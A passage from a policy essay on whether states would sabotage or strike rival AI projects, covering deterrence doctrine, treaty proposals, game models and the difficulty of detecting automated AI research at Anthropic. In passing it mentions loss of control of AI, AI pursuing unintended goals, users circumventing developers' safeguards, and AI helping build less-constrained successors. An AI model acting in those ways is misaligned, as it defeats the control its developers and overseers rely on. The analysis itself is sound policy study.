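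Outside emergencies, a member would first have to try milder measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware if the action was necessary and proportionate. It could not use the danger as a pretext to take territory or change a government. It would also have to state publicly what it was targeting, why, and what would make it stop. Other members would agree not to retaliate against an action that met these terms. Scher and colleagues call this pre-emptive self-defence, though most such strikes would be preventive.

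The authors made the threat explicit because they think it deters better when everyone understands it. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, see some value in ambiguity. A written rule also gives a government considering a strike a standard for checking its case, which neither MAIM nor a general fear of AGI provides.

Article XII requires the agreement's Executive Council to review every Protective Action. If the Council found that a strike was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it could call for sanctions against the attacker or impose limits on the attacker's AI. But the Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus, so if one attacked the other, it could apparently block any finding against itself. Each could also veto a short-notice inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep gathering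 their own intelligence as a safeguard. In a serious dispute between the two, each would then have to judge the evidence alone, as it would without an agreement.

A state could not escape Article XII by leaving the agreement. It would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and other members could still act against it afterwards. The paper also mentions an alternative it did not adopt, in which the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. A government that trusted such a switch would have much less reason to launch an airstrike.

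### What an early line would cost

A ceiling this low would also forbid many AI systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and surrender the American lead. They would prefer to limit models' capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those capabilities before training. To reduce the losses, they would let people keep using existing models and allow for exceptions in areas such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the remaining losses. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) points out that the Second World War took more than 40 per cent of American GDP at its peak, and predicts that a halt would cost far less.

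The comparison will persuade only governments that share the fear of extinction. A trailing state might also like the bargain because a halt would freeze the leader's advantage at a tolerable level. The leader would give up the most, and it has little reason to agree if it believes it could control a superintelligence.

The proposed line is also well below the current frontier. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10²⁵, which is ten times the proposed ceiling. If a state adopted the threshold as its own trigger, its rival would have crossed it long ago, and perhaps its own companies would have too. Scher and colleagues want a low ceiling to allow for better algorithms, and they reply that arms treaties have set limits below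 existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But those powers had agreed to do so. A state acting alone would have to threaten its rival into dismantling an industry, which is much harder than deterring it from starting something new.

Models that already exist are a further difficulty. The draft focuses on training because its authors judged that running the models of August 2025 was not clearly enough to bring superintelligence much closer. In the opening hypothetical, the rival's models already do most of its research. A ban on large training runs would still let those models look for more efficient methods, unless inspectors also controlled what the models worked on. Scher and colleagues say such control would take more invasive measures, and they give this as a reason to stop before anyone builds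 such models.

States would therefore have to accept the limits before they felt threatened. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but they argue against waiting for it, because chips will keep spreading and governments may build secret data centres. MIRI expects that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change minds quickly. It proposes that the United States and China prepare in stages. They would first share limited information and set up secure channels between officials, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

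MIRI cites wartime coalitions as evidence that rivals can cooperate against a common danger, such as when China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. But Japan had already seized Chinese territory by then, and a trigger at chips and data centres is useful only if states agree to it before the danger is that obvious. When Abecassis wrote in April 2025, governments had done little to stop rivals' AI beyond restricting chip exports, and Abecassis left open what would make them go further. The United States, the leader in AI, had imposed most of those restrictions to hold back the trailing state. The largest data centres were already visible, but they had not led any trailing state to threaten a strike.

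## The view that states should not strike, and probably would not

Many strategists, including several at RAND, expect nuclear-armed states to keep tolerating each other's AI projects, no matter how alarming the news from a rival's labs. Some also argue that a government should not threaten a strike, even one it would be willing to launch. That advice could be right even if the forecast is wrong, because the more likely a strike is, the more reason governments have to look for ways to prevent it.

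### What would make a state attack

Burdette and Demelash leave aside whether AGI is technically close and ask what rapid progress towards it would do to relations between states. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the same approach. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes its four variables:

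- the kind of shift in power that a state expects
- how well different preventive actions would work
- what those actions would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, either as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

News about a rival's AI mostly changes how large a shift in power a government expects. In the opening hypothetical, the report that models do most of a laboratory's research might convince the government that a large shift is coming. The government could not learn from the report whether sabotage would work, whether a strike would lead to nuclear war, or what the rival meant to do with its AI. An event in a laboratory could therefore trigger a strike only if the government had already decided that the answers to those questions favoured force.

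According to the later version, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. Clark adds that slow diffusion would lower the risk. If AI takes years to spread through an economy and its armed forces, a state that is behind may believe it can still catch up.

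Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. They find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In a war to preserve a monopoly, the leading state would attack in response to the trailing state's progress towards AGI.

There are good reasons to expect a state with a monopoly on AGI to attack any project that tries to catch up. Once one state has AGI, nobody has to guess whether it is possible, and its owner may be able to fight with less destruction. In Powell's model, a declining state prefers to fight when Δ, the coming fall in its chance of winning, is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the stakes that war would destroy. If war would destroy 30 per cent, the state's chance of winning must be about to fall by more than 43 percentage points. If AGI cut the destruction to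 5 per cent, a fall of little more than 5 points would be enough. But a trailing state that expects such an attack has an extra reason to act early, to stop the monopoly from forming.

The first version of the paper compares the chances of "preventive war" in the two cases, while the later version compares the chances of "preventive attacks". Both describe the probability of war as low. But a state could sabotage a data centre without starting a war, so lesser attacks could still be fairly common.

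### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

Much of the fear of a disabling advantage depends on the idea that advanced AI could protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. Fearon, whose earlier work explained why states fight when they expect to decline, rejects that idea in Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, arguing that AGI will provide neither a reliable "splendid first strike", which would destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it could use them, nor a perfect defence against the missiles that survived. The attacker could not test so complex an operation in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads.

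Destroying every warhead in a rival's arsenal would require near-perfect reliability. If a state has 300 warheads and an attacker can destroy each with 99 per cent reliability, independently of the others, three would survive on average. To have even a 50 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a reliability of about 99.8 per cent for each warhead, and it would have to trust that figure without a full rehearsal.

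If Fearon is right, there is a limit to how bad peace could become for a trailing state. A much richer rival could press it hard over trade or disputed territory, but could not safely invade it. Fearon sees a greater danger in AGI helping individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies through mass subversion. Striking a rival state's data centres would be a poor way to prevent either.

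Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armed forces adapt to their opponents, which limits how easily even a perfect intelligence could win a war. AGI would also face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory between great powers difficult. Preventive conflict over AGI should therefore be unlikely, but only to the extent that policymakers accept this argument.

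Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks this condition is decisive. He argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what the technology can do. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, a state might attack because it fears its rival will soon be capable of one. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state in this position could feel an overwhelming need to strike first.

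Fearon's and Mueller's arguments are compatible, because Fearon describes what AGI could do and Mueller describes what frightened leaders might do. A trailing state could still take reassurance from Fearon's argument. It can disperse its missiles and protect its command systems without knowing anything about the rival's AI, and a government confident in those precautions has less reason to react to news from the rival's laboratories.

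Leaders can also worry too little. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. This makes preventive war less likely, but it also leads governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if its rival's leading AIs were evidently going through an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI. Their reasons for doubting a strike would therefore be weakest if automated research were under way and obvious to outsiders.

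### Whether China expects to lose its power

In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three premises and estimates how likely each is. The United States is the leader in this version, and each premise assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one | Nuclear deterrence may survive superintelligence |
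| China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China cannot trust the United States to respect its sovereignty afterwards | China will fear retaliation and escalation |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | The United States may think that China is bluffing |

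Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent, Delaney's figure for the chance that threats or attacks will hold back American AI in the way MAIM predicts. Multiplying the first two gives 42 per cent, the chance that China attacks effectively, whether or not the United States then gives way. That figure need not conflict with Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes, and considers the most severe actions much less likely than the mildest. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, and lowering the first two to 40 per cent each would reduce the chance of an effective attack to 16 per cent.

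The 70 per cent is a forecast of what China will come to believe. Delaney expects Beijing's awareness to grow as AI becomes more capable, and assumes that Chinese intelligence will follow American laboratories closely. Most accounts of China's current view describe it as calmer. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises reports on official Chinese thinking, according to which Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. They also expect China's freely available models to win influence abroad, even if they are less powerful. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

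Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that held this view would see little reason to attack a data centre built to train these models. But if the sceptics were wrong, Beijing might change its mind only once the evidence was dramatic, with little time left to check it or negotiate.

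Chinese military writing gives some reason for caution about this calm. Patell and Guest quote research by Xiao (2025) on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that played the board game Go better than any human. The researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power and treated private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's. If Chinese planners still think this way, a breakthrough at an American company could alarm them even if Washington had neither declared a national project nor controlled the company's work.

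Most of this evidence is outsiders' summaries of Chinese opinion, and public statements would be weak evidence anyway. A government that feared it was losing would have reasons to sound confident, to reassure its own people and to avoid warning its rival. The state-run *China Daily*'s report of a 3 percent gap is consistent with a government that feels secure or one that only wants to appear so.

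China's confidence probably rests on its ability to follow closely behind the United States. Delaney notes that if China can copy American advances or steal the models, the United States may never gain a large enough lead to threaten it. Chip controls make this less reassuring, because China might match an American model and still lack the computing power to use it on the same scale. Delaney also suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI and so has less to lose if nobody is allowed to build the most advanced systems.

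### What players and game models do

The RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) give some idea of how people respond to a crisis. In the series, called "Day After AGI", participants considered a scenario named Two Moonshots and recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that AGI gave the first state to build it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

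These players disagreed about how to respond to the event in the scenario because they disagreed about what AGI was. The finding about procedures is also worrying, because the officials most inclined to act would have the strongest reason to skip the checks that might reveal a mistake. But an "aggressive response" can mean many things short of a strike, and players who recommend one do not face the consequences. The players also learned from the scenario that somebody had developed AGI, whereas a real government would have to find this out for itself.

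In the war games Abecassis described, players often chose secret sabotage. Such games are better evidence of which options people consider than of how often governments would choose them. They may exaggerate the appeal of sabotage, because players know that a game about an AI race is likely to reach a crisis.

Philip Root uses game models in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and reaches more pessimistic conclusions than Burdette and Demelash. Root starts with a basic game of mutual sabotage, then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition intensifies competition and makes the situation less stable.

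Surprisingly, repetition does not help states cooperate. Rivals who expect to meet again can usually punish cheating later, which gives them a reason to cooperate now. This is probably because a state with a decisive advantage would no longer have to fear punishment. Suppose that each state gains 3 a year if both cooperate, 1 if both sabotage, and 5 in a year when it sabotages a rival that holds back. If each values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's, permanent cooperation is worth 30, while a year of cheating followed by mutual sabotage is worth only 14. But if cheating could also bring permanent dominance, worth 5 every year, cheating becomes the better choice once the chance of dominance exceeds about 44 per cent.

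These numbers are assumptions, as are Root's payoffs, but they support the same conclusion as the RAND exercises, that people become willing to act when they think the first state to succeed will win for good. Root's final model adds dangers that threaten both sides and accumulate over time, including misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. These dangers can create conditions for cooperation, because a state has less to gain from winning the race if it expects to share in the resulting disaster.

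### The case against threatening a strike

Even if some leaders would strike, states should not necessarily organise their relations around the threat. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticises MAIM for doing so, and Mazarr later restated the paper's main objections.

One argument against striking is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage to be easier than this suggests, but the two sides of this debate are partly discussing different aims. Wrecking a country's whole AI industry would require attacks on many sites, while interrupting one project might require very few. A limited attack is therefore a more believable threat, but it would cause a shorter delay, and the leading state would presumably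 protect its next project better.

Mazarr also doubts that any state could have good enough intelligence on a rival's project to justify starting a war, partly because AI development has no obvious threshold at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on talks and early, limited responses to clarify that threshold, which would work better in a slow competition than in a fast one. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence first could then block an attack, so its rival could not wait for the threshold to become clear and would have to strike while the evidence was still weak.

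Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would examine the other's research with near paranoia, knowing the other was doing the same. Ordinary secrecy could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses what made the Cold War stable, because it requires each side to remain ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the danger would exist even if nobody had a doctrine for it. If a trailing state will be tempted to attack anyway, discussing the temptation openly may be safer for both sides. The disagreement is therefore again about how sudden the danger would be.

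Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, at different times in different fields. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, are too complex for greater intelligence to bring steady gains. Discoveries need testing, factories need time to make new products, and many military benefits would take years to appear. On this view, no single moment would give a state complete dominance, so its rival would never reach a point where it had to strike.

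This is a good argument about how AI would affect armies and economies, but it is less convincing about AI research itself. An uneven technology could still be exceptionally good at improving AI. Mazarr accepts that everything could change if a single profound threshold forced a state to confront the possibility of strategic defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja say automated research would be such a threshold.

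### Preparing to survive the transition

A state that does not want to threaten its rival still has to protect itself. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

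In Burdette and Demelash's framework, this strategy makes an attack less useful. The later version of their paper recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development would not depend on a few vulnerable sites. A state gains little from a strike that would delay its rival's project by two weeks instead of a year, even if it is sure that the rival has automated its research. A government that adopts the strategy therefore does not have to predict which event would frighten its rival.

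Mueller's chapter for Perry World House lists such protection with two other ways to prevent an attack. A state can threaten to retaliate, although this works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to blame. It can also reward its rival for holding back, for example by sharing technology or being more open about its projects. Mazarr combines several of these measures in a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-related emergencies.

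These measures could also help a trailing state. If it can survive a cyberattack, restore its power grid and keep its nuclear forces safe, a rival's breakthrough is less threatening, and the state can wait for better evidence before deciding what to do.

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that when the leading state fortifies its data centres, it looks like a bid for dominance. Fortification also takes time, so a trailing state that sees the leader start to move data centres underground may conclude that it can attack successfully this year but not next year. The construction could then trigger a strike, even though it isn't evidence of how good the leader's AI is. Protecting sites gradually, before anyone believes that AGI is close, would reduce this danger.

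Delaney observes that the advice depends on which outcome a government prefers. Someone who wants MAIM to work would keep security at AI laboratories below the highest level so that rivals could see what they were doing, and would build data centres away from cities and military bases so that sabotage would kill fewer people. Someone who wants the United States to race ahead instead would harden the sites and promise severe retaliation. Research on verification, and on making AI do what its developers intend, would help in either case.

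### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest propose that the leader try to reduce its rival's fear directly through "restraint", by which they mean a decision by the United States not to threaten the survival of other states, even if AI gave it the power to do so easily. The United States could still develop powerful AI. They compare this to US decisions during the Cold War to design nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war, and they argue that restraint would serve American interests by making a very costly war less likely.

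The leader's promise of restraint is hard to believe because the leader could break it once it became much stronger. This is known as the commitment problem. States often try to make their promises believable by making a sacrifice that an insincere state would refuse to make. Patell and Guest show that this can fail badly when dominance is at stake. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 50 to a state that means to show restraint, and 100 to an aggressive state that is waiting to overpower its rivals. Both will make a sacrifice of 40, so the rival learns nothing from it. If the sacrifice rises to 60, only the aggressive state will make it.

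A penalty that the leader faces only if it breaks its promise is more useful. Breaking a public pledge, for example, would damage the leader's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that the damage would be large enough. American voters might forgive a broken promise to an adversary, and a dominant state would no longer need other countries' good opinion. They have more hope for escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets, then recover them if it kept its word and lose them if it didn't. But the assets would have to be worth more than dominance, and no state has much experience with this kind of arrangement.

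The leader could also try to make the feared action impossible by building AI that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuses to help overpower another country. Developers could start by writing respect for other states' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how an AI system should behave. This would send a signal but would not be a guarantee, because users already get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. An AI that refused to design a weapon might also make scientific discoveries that help people design one, or help build a successor without the same limits. Hardware that could enforce such limits may take several years to develop.

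A rival could rely on such a guarantee only after verifying that the AI systems it knows about have the promised limits and that the leader has no other powerful systems. Ruling out other systems would probably require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States.

Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will obtain it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall risk is 12.5 per cent. If China would attack only when the risk exceeded 10 per cent, the United States could prevent the attack by persuading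 China that the last probability was only 40 per cent, which would lower the overall risk to 10 per cent. The promise would not have to be fully convincing, and it would not have to last for ever if China expected to catch up later.

Regular diplomacy could help, even though private promises are easy to make. Repeated contact would let American officials learn whether their assurances were working and whether China was considering an attack. It would also give China new evidence of American intentions whenever the leadership changed.

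Restraint and physical protection are harder to combine than their supporters suggest. Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure so that no rival could destroy it, but Patell and Guest's strongest guarantees require the rival to know that no secret data centres exist. A leading state that hides its data centres may survive a strike, but a worried rival will find it harder to confirm that there are no secret ones to target.

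## Whether outsiders can tell that AI research has been automated

A government that plans to act when a rival automates its AI research has to recognise the change from abroad. The change has no exact date, because a laboratory gives its models a growing share of the work over months or years. Automating the first half of that work does not speed up the research very much.

### Why the early signs look ordinary

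The earlier formula for the speedup from automation becomes simpler if AI does its share of the work, *f*, in almost no time instead of 100 times as fast as people. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*)

This overstates the gains near full automation, but the pattern is the same. The table shows an imaginary laboratory that automates another 2 per cent of the original work every month.

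| Share of work automated | Speed of research | Month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times the old pace | 25 |
| 80 per cent | 5 times | 40 |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | 45 |
| 99 per cent | 100 times | 49 to 50 |

After two years the laboratory works about twice as fast as before, which a foreign intelligence service could attribute to hiring or better chips. The later rise from five times to 100 times takes less than ten months. The laboratory automates at the same rate throughout, so nothing unusual happens inside it when the danger begins. A service that waited for a tenfold speedup would have less than five months left before research reached 100 times its original speed.

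Automation probably speeds up real research less than the formula suggests, because experiments need chips and time. AI may write the code for a training run in minutes, but the run can still occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If waiting for experiments makes up 30 per cent of a project, research can go at most 3.3 times as fast, even with all the human work automated. A laboratory with this limit would be less dangerous than the formula suggests, but also harder to spot, because it could be fully automated and still look only moderately fast.

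The formula also treats research as a fixed list of tasks, all of them needed. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speedup at 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 or 1.2 times for overall AI progress. The second figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, and progress also comes from more computing power and data.

These complications make public statistics hard to interpret. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, applied several economic models to that figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. That conclusion assumes that the code is no worse and no more verbose than before, and some of Kwa's colleagues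 disagree with it. A comment under Kwa's post adds that producing code more easily lets a team test more ideas, but the team may not find good ones any more often. A foreign analyst who knew exactly how much code a company was shipping would therefore still have to guess how much its research had sped up.

### Steps too small to answer

Gradual automation makes salami slicing easier, a familiar problem in deterrence in which a rival advances by steps too small to provoke a response. Abecassis makes this argument in MIRI's critique of MAIM, predicting that the speedup AI gives researchers will increase smoothly over time, and compares the problem to deterrence in Ukraine and Taiwan.

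A laboratory can automate its research in steps that are each too small to provoke a rival, even if it doesn't plan to do so. Anthropic describes its history as a series of stages. Its staff wrote everything themselves until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots. Coding agents later wrote whole files, and agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The remaining stage, in which agents build and train their successors, has not yet been reached. Each change made somebody's job easier, and a rival that had tolerated one would have found it hard to explain why the next was unacceptable.

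Measurement error makes the steps even harder to see. Suppose that research speeds up by 5 per cent a month and that a foreign intelligence service's estimates can be off by 25 per cent in either direction. Each month's change will be smaller than the possible error, yet the pace will double in about 14 months.

A state could respond to the total speedup in a rival's AI research instead of the latest small improvement. It could, for example, decide to act when research reaches twice its old pace. It would then need to know the old pace, the new one and the cause of the difference. Anthropic set itself a threshold of this kind, and its experience in late 2026 is the best available test of whether anyone can tell when a laboratory has crossed one.

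### What invited evaluators found

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the automation of research caused this progress, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

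METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, examined the question from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

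METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4.

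METR's estimate of the cause is even less certain. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but it thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic had also not fully automated its research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon. A laboratory may therefore have doubled its pace without meeting the definition of fully autonomous research that *Superintelligence Strategy* uses as a warning sign.

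METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on that point.

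The change in how people work may be much larger than the doubling suggests. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, reasons that if overall progress has doubled without faster growth in training compute, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product, so with the same chips, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Taking this into account, Cotra roughly estimates that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. The company's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

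An analyst working only from Anthropic's published figures could easily miss a large speedup in its AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If AI does a share *f* of the work, the simple formula 1/(1 − *f*) gives a speedup of only 1.35 at 26 per cent, while a tenfold speedup would require 90 per cent. The reported figure and a much larger speedup could still both be accurate, because the people who lead the other 74 per cent also use Claude, so the share Claude leads is not the same as *f*.

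Public models were not a much better guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), concedes that public models alone could suggest one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration became clear only when Anthropic's internal models were included. Even specialists had expected less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks specialists should have expected the acceleration, since people at the laboratories had been saying openly that it was coming.

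### Two verdicts on one threshold

What outsiders learn about the automation of AI research can depend heavily on how a company words its statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in a public risk report in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in a private version of the report, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

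METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had written that the argument in Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

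In early November Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, the document it had to give investors before selling shares to the public, that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on the overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A technical document dated one day earlier said that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, had not met the threshold, but called this conclusion uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research and the technical document concerns a single model.

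A company can reasonably raise an alarm based on a forecast, because if the forecast is wrong, the result is only some unnecessary caution. If a state used the company's threshold to decide when to use force, it would be attacking because of a rival's prediction about its own AI research.

Anthropic invited METR in, gave it access to internal data and let it question staff, and METR still could not say with confidence whether the pace had risen by a third or tripled. A foreign intelligence service would normally know less. Its spies might see redacted documents that METR could only allude to, but they would still have to interpret them. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. Some of what a rival wants to know is therefore unknown even inside the company.

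### Arnold's four problems

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold had argued a year earlier that MAIM requires states to see rival projects more clearly than they will be able to. His article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, identifies four obstacles: the visible signs of progress are poor measures of it, progress may come in bursts, the work may spread across many sites, and spying can itself cause a crisis. These obstacles could lead a state to attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

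The visible signs of AI progress are chips, computing power and data centres. Arnold thinks that new algorithms and model designs, and more efficient ways of learning from data, may matter as much but leave far fewer traces, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed when its R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. METR's assessment supports this part of the argument, because METR attributed none of Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in training compute. An intelligence service that forecast progress by counting chips would therefore have expected the old pace to continue.

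Arnold also doubts that governments could keep up with a sudden advance. In the fastest scenarios that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described, AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, and no intelligence service could investigate, report and obtain a decision in that time. Slower scenarios are a problem too. Anthropic's acceleration began in about October 2025, and METR's estimate appeared 13 months later. A service that watched continuously might have been quicker, since METR began work only the following August, but the assessment alone took 11 weeks. A delay of that length would use up about half of the five months that the imaginary laboratory needed to go from a tenfold speedup to a hundredfold one.

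Dispersal seems the least serious of the four problems for now. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. An intelligence service doesn't have to watch them all as closely if only a few could automate their research. Dispersal would matter more if better algorithms let smaller laboratories catch up. Arnold thinks China has the easier task now because security at American companies is lax, whereas Chinese companies have close ties to a government that restricts foreign spying much more tightly. But China's leading companies release many of their models for anyone to download, so American analysts can examine those.

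Finally, Arnold worries that rivals may not accept being spied on. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some espionage because it reassured both, but some botched missions still brought them close to dangerous escalation. With AI, a spy checking a rival's progress may also bring back information that helps their own side catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. They say that frightened states left to themselves would attack early or by mistake, and that the talks and inspections MAIM recommends would give them better information. They suggest using technology to verify where chips are and AI to help inspect data centres.

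They are right that governments will be badly informed whatever doctrine they adopt. But a government that has to decide this year gets no better evidence from this reply, and a threat can make the evidence worse. Anthropic published its figures and let METR in when doing so carried little risk of attack. If Beijing had announced that it would sabotage any laboratory whose research had doubled in speed, the same disclosures would have put the company's data centres at risk. Inspections might solve this problem if letting inspectors in made a laboratory safer. Until then, a threat gives the leader a new reason to keep quiet about exactly what the trailing state needs to know.

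### Secrecy and deception

Arnold expects a state in this position to go further and spread false information that makes its AI look less advanced than it is. China, for example, would want both to avoid sabotage and to win the race, and AI could help it design the deception. Withholding information might work nearly as well. A laboratory could keep its best models for internal use, release weaker ones on the usual schedule, and say that its models only assist with research that they actually lead.

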